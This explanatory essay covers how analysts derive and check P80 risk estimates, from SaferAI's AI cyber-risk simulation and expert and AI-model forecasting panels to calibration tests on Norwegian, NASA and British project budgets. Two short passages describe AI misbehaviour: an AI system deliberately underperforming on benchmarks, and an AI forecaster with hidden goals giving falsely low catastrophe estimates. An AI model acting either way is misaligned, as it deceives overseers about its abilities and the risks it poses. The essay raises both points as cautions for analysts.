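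Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. People who think AGI will resemble the arrival of humans among other animals should worry more than people who think it will resemble an asteroid. The essay is useful as a starting point for further argument, which is how Freitas-Groff offers its numbers.

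It does not produce a distribution with a meaningful P80. Oxford Global Projects could test whether tunnels belong in the same reference class as bridges because both had known overruns, but superhuman AGI has no outcomes to compare with those of asteroids or inventions. An analyst also can't sort the five averages and call the fourth a P80, since adding a few more kinds of natural disaster to the list would lower it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject extinction estimates as a guide to policy, partly because they see no suitable reference class.

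### Simulating a list of risks

The Monte Carlo simulation of the $1,000 project started from that project's own risks. The estimator can base each risk's range on past projects but still decides which risks to list. Oxford Global Projects considers reference classes more reliable early in a project and simulation more informative once the team has settled the design. Teams can also use both methods. If the simulated P80 is far below the P80 from past projects, the team has probably missed or misjudged some risks.

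Murray, Barrett and colleagues, who work with the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, adapted this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps.

**1. Choose scenarios.** The modellers build scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They chose nine of the 560 combinations that their cyber categories allow. These range from invoice fraud by an amateur to sabotage of a large electricity network by a state. One is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people with $1 million in resources breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's files, encrypts them and demands about $100,000.

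**2. The modellers break each scenario into parameters.** They calculate the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In a hypothetical example, if 100 gangs each made 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The modellers then break down the chance of success by the steps of an attack, such as gaining access and avoiding detection.

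**3. Estimate a baseline without AI.** The estimate draws on incident reports, data from police and security companies, and a review by a cybersecurity expert.

**4. Choose indicators of AI's abilities.** The cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty.

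**5. Estimate the uplift from AI.** In this method, uplift means the change in risk when attackers use AI, not an addition to a budget. For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the value of each parameter if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, one for every combination of ten parameters and five difficulty levels. This took so much work that the modellers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts in the other eight scenarios.

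To combine the experts' estimates, the modellers fit a distribution to each expert's answer for each parameter. In each simulation run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected annual loss. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of expected losses, from which an analyst can read a P50 or P80.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

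The methodology paper includes baseline estimates for three steps of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each estimate is the step's average success rate across many attempts, assuming the earlier steps worked.

| Step | P5 | Most likely | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting the company's files | 75% | 90% | 95% |

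Multiplying the most likely values gives a 32% chance of completing all three steps. Multiplying the P5 values gives about 4%, and the P95 values give 77%. These are too extreme to be the P5 and P95 of the combined chance, because three independent errors would rarely all be so large in the same direction. Still, the success rate is very uncertain even before AI is added to the model, and the modellers warn that the evidence behind all three steps is weak.

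When Murray and colleagues added AI to the ransomware scenario in the cyber paper, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its average was above its P75. If it were lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, its P80 would be at least three times its P50, so a funder's budget would depend heavily on which of the two it used.

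The estimated loss with the best AI of autumn 2025 was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the high values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how they expressed uncertainty. The modellers describe all the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

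### The expected loss and the loss in a given year

A P80 from this simulation is a level that the *expected* annual loss has an 80% chance of not exceeding, which is different from a P80 for next year's actual loss. Each run draws one set of parameters and calculates the average result they imply, without simulating which attacks succeed that year. Murray and colleagues state in the methodology paper that all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the parameters.

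Suppose we know that attackers have a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout. No parameter is uncertain, so every run gives an expected loss of $1 billion, and the P50, P80 and P95 of expected loss are all $1 billion. But the actual annual loss has a 90% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being $10 billion, so its P80 is zero and its P95 is $10 billion.

A two-level simulation would fix this. The computer would draw a set of parameters, simulate many possible years with them, then draw another set and repeat. Murray and colleagues mention this option but leave it out to keep the first version simple. The omission hardly matters for common attacks, because if 10,000 independent attacks of similar size succeed in an average year, luck typically moves the total by only about 1%. But for an attack that succeeds once a decade, luck matters far more than any plausible error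 in the average.

A reader could easily miss the distinction. The abstract of the methodology paper gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of what the method can establish. The simulation supports only the kind of statement given in the introduction, where the analyst is 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The cyber paper acknowledges that decision makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which an exceedance curve shows.

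The method probably also understates the expected loss when damage has a fat tail, meaning that rare events account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues make this point and recommend modelling those events separately. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range for the average damage, but few people can intuitively factor very rare disasters into an average. If a typical attack costs $100,000 but one in 10,000 costs $10 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, and more than 90% of it comes from the rare disaster. An expert who pictures ordinary attacks might give a range of $50,000 to $500,000, which excludes the true average. The fitted distribution for damage also has a fixed maximum, so no number of runs can produce a larger value.

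### Paths missing from the model

The simulation can only include routes to harm that somebody has written down. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by a route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not covered every route.

Unmodelled paths have the greatest effect when the modelled risk is small. The analyst who was 50% confident that the frequency of a catastrophe was 0.2% and 30% confident that it was 1% had a P50 of 0.2% and a P80 of 1%. If unmodelled paths independently add a 1% chance, the P50 rises to about 1.2% and the P80 to about 2%. The original P50 would then be too low by a factor of about six, and running the model more times would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

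Breaking a scenario into finer steps can make this worse. Murray and colleagues explain that an expert can judge whether a state could break into a network by drawing on a general sense of how often states succeed. If the modellers instead ask about three specific ways in, each question is easier to answer, but the total omits every other way in. They therefore stop dividing a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

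Whole scenarios are missing too. The modellers favoured attacks with historical precedents and argue that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for ransomware, but it would be a poor assumption for catastrophe, where new kinds of attack are much of the worry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts, reaches a similar conclusion about methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Engineers there can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but general-purpose AI has too many uses, in too many settings, for anyone to do the same.

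The cyber models also leave out factors that would tend to lower the estimated loss. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, as if developers' safeguards did nothing, and they omit new defences, including those that use AI. An analyst therefore can't correct the total simply by adding a margin for missing attacks.

Past overruns on road projects would reveal a serious omission from a causal model, because they include the effects of risks that planners forgot. Ransomware losses could provide a similar check, since victims and insurers record at least some of them. The only comparable check for a catastrophe would come from reference classes like those of Freitas-Groff, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so they would rarely show that the model had left out a path to catastrophe.

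### Multiplying five P80s

Even with a complete list of parameters, the P80 depends on whether they tend to be high together. Suppose a loss is the product of five uncertain factors, each lognormal with a P80 twice its median. Multiplying the five medians gives the median loss. Multiplying the five P80s gives 2⁵, or 32, times as much.

If the factors are independent, 32 times the median is far above the P80 of the loss. All five factors would exceed their own P80s only about once in 3,000 cases, and a high value for one is usually offset by a low value for another. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product is √5 times the spread of one factor, not five times. The P80 of the loss is therefore 2^√5, or about 4.7, times the median.

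A value 32 times the median is at about the 97th percentile. A P80 lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, and five such steps, divided by a spread of √5, come to 1.88 standard deviations. This holds however wide the factors' distributions are, provided they are equally wide.

If the factors are fully dependent, they all reach their P80s together, so the product of the P80s is the P80 of the loss. The next table adds an intermediate case in which the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5.

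| Dependence between factors | P80 of the loss, as a multiple of the median | Percentile reached by multiplying the five P80s |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7 | 97th |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 14.7 | 86th |
| Fully dependent | 32 | 80th |

An analyst who misjudges how factors depend on each other can report a P80 that is too high or too low. Multiplying the P80s of independent factors gives a P97, not a P80. If the factors are fully dependent but the analyst simulates them as independent, the reported P80 will be 4.7 times the median, which is only about the 65th percentile. Project teams can make the first mistake when they add up costs. If five work packages have independent, equally uncertain, normally distributed costs, a budget that adds their P80s is a P97 budget.

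The factors in an AI risk model are likely to depend on each other. A more capable AI system could help with several steps of an attack, and the higher success rate could attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models still assume independent parameters, and call the assumption "rarely justified". Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both SaferAI papers, co-wrote this criticism. The number of relationships to estimate grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 pairs with ten.

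SaferAI's simulation captures some dependence between parameters. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and every parameter for a given level of AI ability. Because each run uses a single expert's answers, someone who expects AI to help attackers a lot can raise all the parameters together. But the model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success. It also does not account for the possibility that benchmark scores understate an AI system's abilities, either because evaluators failed to bring them out fully or because the system deliberately performed badly. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that this error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

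## Building the distribution from expert panels and AI forecasters

A causal model leaves out every route to catastrophe that its builders did not think of. People who give one probability for the whole event can allow for such routes without naming them. This is the main attraction of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. However, readers cannot check an expert's intuition the way they can check a model's parameters one by one.

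### How a panel reaches a number

The organisers of a panel define an event and an end date. Each participant first gives an estimate alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. Participants then see one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them and revise their own. The organisers pool the answers into one figure, often the median. The Delphi study of 272 experts described earlier went through three rounds.

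The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, relied heavily on discussion among experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, which the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

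The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting details of the original forecast in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The institute's current panel relies less on persuasion and more on repeated surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute can repeat a question later to see whether their views have changed.

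### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for estimates under a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

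In September, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which it asks AI models nearly the same question. The table gives the panel's median expert forecasts and the median model forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
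| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Every figure is below 20%, so the P80 death toll is below the threshold in all of these forecasts. The institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk. That matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one.

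The experts' overall figures imply a fairly steady risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout the century. AIRO's imply a risk of nearly 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, more than twice the rate before or after. A government deciding when to act would find this difference as useful as the totals. These annual rates are rough, because the median at one date may come from a different expert or model than the median at another.

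The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects probabilities from four AI models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute uses the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, but takes only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

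For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 gave a much lower figure. Four forecasts are too few to give a meaningful P80, and their range measures disagreement between models, not the uncertainty in each model's forecast.

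AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI-related incidents at several levels of severity, which gives points on an exceedance curve. A level can be reached through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. One level, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million. The panel's question about smaller disasters had a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, which would be $2 billion per death if the two were meant to be equivalent. An analyst therefore can't put both sets of forecasts on one curve without first separating the deaths from the money.

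### Asking for a best guess and a range

Experts on a panel can give a whole distribution when the unknown is a date or an amount. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those years are the P25, P50 and P75 for the date, and an analyst can read them much like points on a project's cost curve.

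Ranges are harder to interpret when the unknown is itself a probability. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model also gave a lower and an upper bound "such that you are 90% confident the probability lies between them". But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so nobody will observe the true probability and be able to check it against the bounds. One respondent might report how far a year of research could move their estimate, while another might report the range of answers they expect from other well-informed people. Organisers who want to pool these ranges should tell all respondents which kind to give.

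Individual public estimates rarely come with a range. In September 2026, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off a public argument about such numbers, which grew after Evan Hubinger, the head of the company's Alignment Science team, joined in. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave "at least" a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving an end date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without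 regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

An analyst can't sort these numbers and read off a P80, because one is a lower bound, one has no end date and one assumes that governments and companies do nothing. Each is also at most one point on an exceedance curve. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction could think that a catastrophe killing 10 million people is almost certain or very unlikely.

The choice of estimate can still greatly affect an analysis's results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI developers and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, based on a forecast from the AI Futures Project. Under that assumption, a shared rule on speed cuts the probability by 69 percentage points. When the model instead uses 25%, Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of AI takeover by 2100, the same rule cuts it by 21 points. Running both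 cases is better than running one, but a funder would still need to know how much weight to give each.

### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

The adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier followed up the tournament by examining why people disagree about the risk from AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

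Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Both also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups were again disagreeing about reference classes. The concerned participants had in mind the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, while the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

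An analyst who needs one probability has to combine the 20% and 0.12% estimates. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 10%. The analyst could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is about six times as large, even though both methods weight the two estimates equally.

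The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one group has the correct picture of the world and the analyst doesn't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, the overall probability is about 10%. A funder who wants to calculate expected harm needs this number. The mean's weakness is that it hardly depends on how low the low estimate is. If the sceptics had said 0.00012%, a thousand times less, the mean would still be about 10%. In a panel of 100 people, one person who answers 100% guarantees a mean of at least 1%.

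The case for the geometric mean is that forecasters often share roughly the same picture and make errors that multiply the odds by some factor, so someone who is ten times too high cancels out someone who is ten times too low. It uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities, 1.5% for a catastrophe and 89.4% for no catastrophe, don't add up to 100%. Another advantage is that a discovery that multiplies both groups' odds by ten also multiplies the pooled odds by ten. With the arithmetic mean, the analyst would have to change the weights as well as the forecasts, since the discovery makes it more likely that the concerned group is right.

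A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, and an answer of 100% has infinite odds. Kauk notes that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents answered 0% and others 100%. The geometric mean of their odds is therefore undefined unless the analyst changes or drops some answers.

After eight weeks of discussion, the disagreement in the collaboration seems to come more from two different views of the world than from random error around a shared one. That favours the arithmetic mean, but the analyst still has to justify equal weights.

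The weights matter even more for a percentile. With equal weights, the P80 of the two groups' views is the concerned group's 20%, because the sceptics account for only half the weight. The next table shows the P80 when the analyst gives the concerned group less weight.

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | P80 of the two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 20% |
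| 21% | 4.3% | 0.37% | 20% |
| 19% | 3.9% | 0.33% | 0.12% |

Between the last two rows, both means fall by about a tenth, while the P80 falls by a factor of more than 160. No one can defend choosing a weight of 21% over 19%, so an analyst who reports this P80 should also say how close the weight is to the point where the P80 jumps.

The institute usually reports medians, which a few extreme answers don't change much. But medians work poorly for a panel split in half. If every sceptic in the collaboration gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, the median of all 22 estimates would be the average of the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's. The other 20 participants could change their estimates a lot without affecting it.

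The choice of rule matters much less when the groups' estimates are closer together. The institute also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, and both kinds of mean come to about 35%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI might cause severe harm and what kind. An analyst who reports only the figures for existential catastrophe by 2100 will miss this.

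### Whose uncertainty a percentile describes

The P80 of a panel's best guesses reflects how much the experts disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. Suppose ten experts all give a best guess of 3%, and each thinks that further research could move it to anywhere from 1% to 10%. Every percentile of their best guesses is 3%, despite that uncertainty. Now suppose that every expert is certain, but half put the probability at 1% and the other half at 30%. The P80 of their best guesses is then 30%.

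In the 2023 survey of researchers, 1,321 people answered the question that Kauk later gave to the AI models. He reports that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. This range reflects differences between researchers, and each researcher's own range of uncertainty may have been narrower.

If every participant gives a range, an analyst can pool the ranges as SaferAI's simulation does, by drawing from a randomly chosen participant's distribution in each run. The pooled distribution includes both individual uncertainty and disagreement among participants. Taking the mean or median of everyone's P80s is simpler, but it gives a typical participant's P80 and leaves out most of the disagreement.

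About 51% of the variance in the 2025 panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, according to Bazir. Removing that part would shrink the standard deviation by about 30%, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. The $93 billion P75 for cybercrime losses in 2031 may leave out this disagreement. If it is the median of the experts' own P75s, it is probably too low, and so is the P80 of about $100 billion derived from it.

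### Who answers and how the question is worded

People who agree to spend months forecasting extinction risk are unusual. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). In the adversarial collaboration, staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. This is a reasonable way to find people who hold a particular view, but their 20% estimate cannot represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

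A broad survey reduces the problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 researcher survey contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no special reason to reply. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result, but it doesn't rule out bias in the other direction or among the 85% who didn't reply. For example, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

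Small changes in wording produced inconsistent answers. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version had no end date and did not specify how AI would cause the outcome. The second was limited to the next 100 years, and the third to cases where humans could not control advanced AI. The general version includes every case covered by the other two, so its probability should be at least as high, but its median was 5% and one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%. No individual gave contradictory answers, because different people answered each version. Still, a report that quoted only one version would have left out a twofold difference between medians.

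When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a "1-in-X" chance of extinction instead of a percentage, and gave them examples of rare events such as death by lightning, their estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Critics suspect that asking for a percentage nudges people towards numbers between 1 and 99. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. This is a fair defence of the researchers' median, but nobody has reported running the same experiment on experts. A careful organiser would randomly assign half of a panel to each format and publish both results.

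O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise asking AI researchers for extinction probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, their survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% put existential risk first when asked to describe their concerns in their own words. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people invited to the survey replied. The 3% finding is also compatible with the extinction probabilities reported in other surveys, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

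*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. An analyst can't turn this result into a probability, because someone might support a slowdown over a 1% risk of extinction, while someone who sees a 20% risk might oppose a slowdown because they think it wouldn't work.

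### Asking AI models about the risk from AI

AI forecasters don't get tired or drop out, so AIRO can ask them every week about many events, dates and levels of harm. The best ones now do about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions. They can also quickly estimate how one development would affect another. In September, for example, AIRO asked its models to suppose that AI abilities would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts six months later. Their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% estimate to about 0.67%.

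Kauk's results show why agreement among models is weak evidence. The 241 models, from 33 developers, gave a median estimate of 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models disagreed far less than the human researchers did. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls or experts, and the training data may have included the question and its published answers. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments.

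A sample of 241 related models contains much less information than 241 independent ones would. If every pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 would be about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters, and adding another thousand models would barely help. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, so their errors may be strongly correlated too.

AIRO's models can also search the web, where the human panel's forecasts are available. If they rely on those forecasts, an analyst who averages AIRO with the panel will count the panel's opinion twice. The institute could test for this by running the models with and without access to published estimates of AI risk. To test the effect of training data, Kauk suggests that developers train a model without such estimates and see whether its answer changes, though this would be more expensive.

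Some of the differences between models could reflect real information. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's analysis, a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Models that reasoned for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the top of their range. More capable models may give higher estimates because they understand better what AI can do, because they have absorbed more of what worried people have written, or because their developers trained them to acknowledge the risk. The data can't separate these explanations.

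An AI forecaster might also mislead deliberately. One of the main routes to catastrophe is an AI system that hides its goals from its developers, and such a system would have a reason to give a low probability if it were among the forecasters. Its forecast would therefore be least trustworthy when this danger is real. Human experts may also have financial or professional interests in the answer, but the panel's organizers can ask them to declare those interests and can recruit people with different ones.

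## Testing calibration where outcomes are known

Causal models, expert panels and AI forecasters can all produce a P80. An analyst can check whether about 80% of these figures hold only where outcomes are known, as they are for roads, spacecraft and oil fields.

### The coverage test

The analyst collects past P80 cost estimates from one method, adjusts each final cost to the price level used in its estimate, and counts how many final costs did not exceed their estimates. The same test works for P50 estimates.

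Small samples make the result hard to interpret. Four or more of ten sound, independent P80s will fail about 12% of the time, but eight or more of 20, the same proportion, will fail only about 3% of the time. For each sample size, the next table shows a failing score that sound P80s would reach about 3% of the time, and the chance of catching P80s that are really P70s or P60s.

| Projects | Failing score (P80s that held) | Chance of catching a P70 | Chance of catching a P60 |
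|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 15% | 37% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 23% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 70% | over 99% |

With 20 projects, the test will usually fail to detect that a "P80" is really a P70. It is even weaker in practice, because projects from the same agency and decade share contractors, estimators and steel prices. If one price surge pushes ten projects over budget, those ten overruns are not independent evidence about the estimates.

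Australia's Department of Finance says that too few budgets fall after First Stage. Checking how budgets change after that point is a quicker version of the test, because it does not require the final cost. But the department does not say how many budgets fall, so nobody can work out how far the figures are from P50.

### Norway's P50 and P85 figures

Norway has published much more. Before its quality assurance scheme began in 2000, a government working group found overruns in eight of 11 large projects. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) reports that 32 of the first 40 projects studied under the scheme stayed within the cost frame set by parliament, which is normally close to P85. If the P85s were sound, 32 or fewer of 40 projects would stay within the frame about a quarter of the time, so this early result was encouraging.

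Calibration looks worse in larger samples. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) covers 96 projects, about 25% of which overran. If the budgets were true P85s, that many overruns would occur less than 1% of the time. However, *The State Project Model* (2025), from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, explains that the budget is normally P85 minus a "reduction list" of savings the agency can make if money runs short, so the real confidence level is somewhat lower. If it was about P80, the result could easily be due to chance.

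*State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 41% of 94 projects finished below their P50 target, slightly less than the expected 50%, and that the average project exceeded its target by 4.4%. If the targets were well calibrated, a share that low would occur about 6% of the time. At worst, the targets were mildly optimistic, and *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) found the P50s of 69 large Norwegian projects to be fairly accurate and unbiased.

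The same evaluation found that the projects' ranges were reasonably well calibrated overall but did not show which projects had more uncertain costs. A coverage test cannot detect this problem. An agency could produce such ranges by adding the same percentage to every budget, whether for an office block or an undersea tunnel. About 80% of its projects might then stay within their P80 estimates, but the funder would not know which project needed the larger reserve.

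The Norwegian results also leave out projects that are still under construction. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that 111 projects finished 5% below budget on average, but ten months late, and warned about large projects then in progress. *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) lists some of them, including a life science building that is 84% over budget and a Viking Age museum that is 41% over. Troubled projects often take longer to finish, so a sample of completed projects tends to look too good. Welde also points to cost increases before parliament's funding decision. The test misses these because the estimators set the P85 after the increases.

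### NASA's 70% rule

NASA's evidence is more limited. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) reviewed the 22 projects that had completed the required analysis since 2009 and concluded that the policy seemed to be helping. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) compared 13 missions that had the analysis with 25 that did not. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0% with the analysis and 27.5% without it.

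This comparison does not directly test the 70% figure. Prince, who managed a NASA cost office, measured growth from each project team's estimate at the preliminary design review. The rule applies to a later figure, the baseline that agency leaders commit to after seeing the analysis.

Prince also lists baselines and final costs, which allow a rough count. Of the 13 missions with the analysis, six finished within their original cost baseline. If each had a 70% chance of doing so, six or fewer would succeed about 6% of the time. The chance of meeting the budget alone should be higher than 70%, because the 70% is for meeting both the budget and the schedule.

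One of the seven overruns is the Mars Science Laboratory, which cost 121% more than its $711 million baseline. The Inspector General lists this mission's analysis under a revised baseline, so the $711 million was probably never a 70% figure. Without that mission, six of 12 overran. If the 70% figures were sound, six or more of 12 missions would overrun about 12% of the time. The count is also uncertain, because the NuSTAR space telescope cost 5.4% less than its $109.9 million baseline in one of Prince's tables and 5.6% more in another. At most, these results show that the 70% figures have probably been somewhat optimistic.

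### Transport and water projects

About eight in ten of the 977 British road projects in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which date from 1954 to 2019, cost more than their base estimate. That makes the base estimate about a P20, close to the P15 in the Australian example. The data cannot be used to test P80s, because they measure overruns against a base cost with no contingency.

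The Department for Transport also commissioned a review of these data, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021). The review recommended comparing reference class forecasts with actual costs since 2004 and testing the uplifts on projects left out of the calculation. A P80 uplift is calculated from past projects, so without such tests its coverage of new ones is unknown.

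De Reyck and colleagues also report a success, from Network Rail's improvement and renewal projects. They compared final costs with the average forecast from a risk analysis at three successive planning stages. The median overrun was 0%, 0% and −1%, so about half the projects cost more than forecast and half cost less. These are mostly small, familiar jobs, and a railway company does thousands of them.

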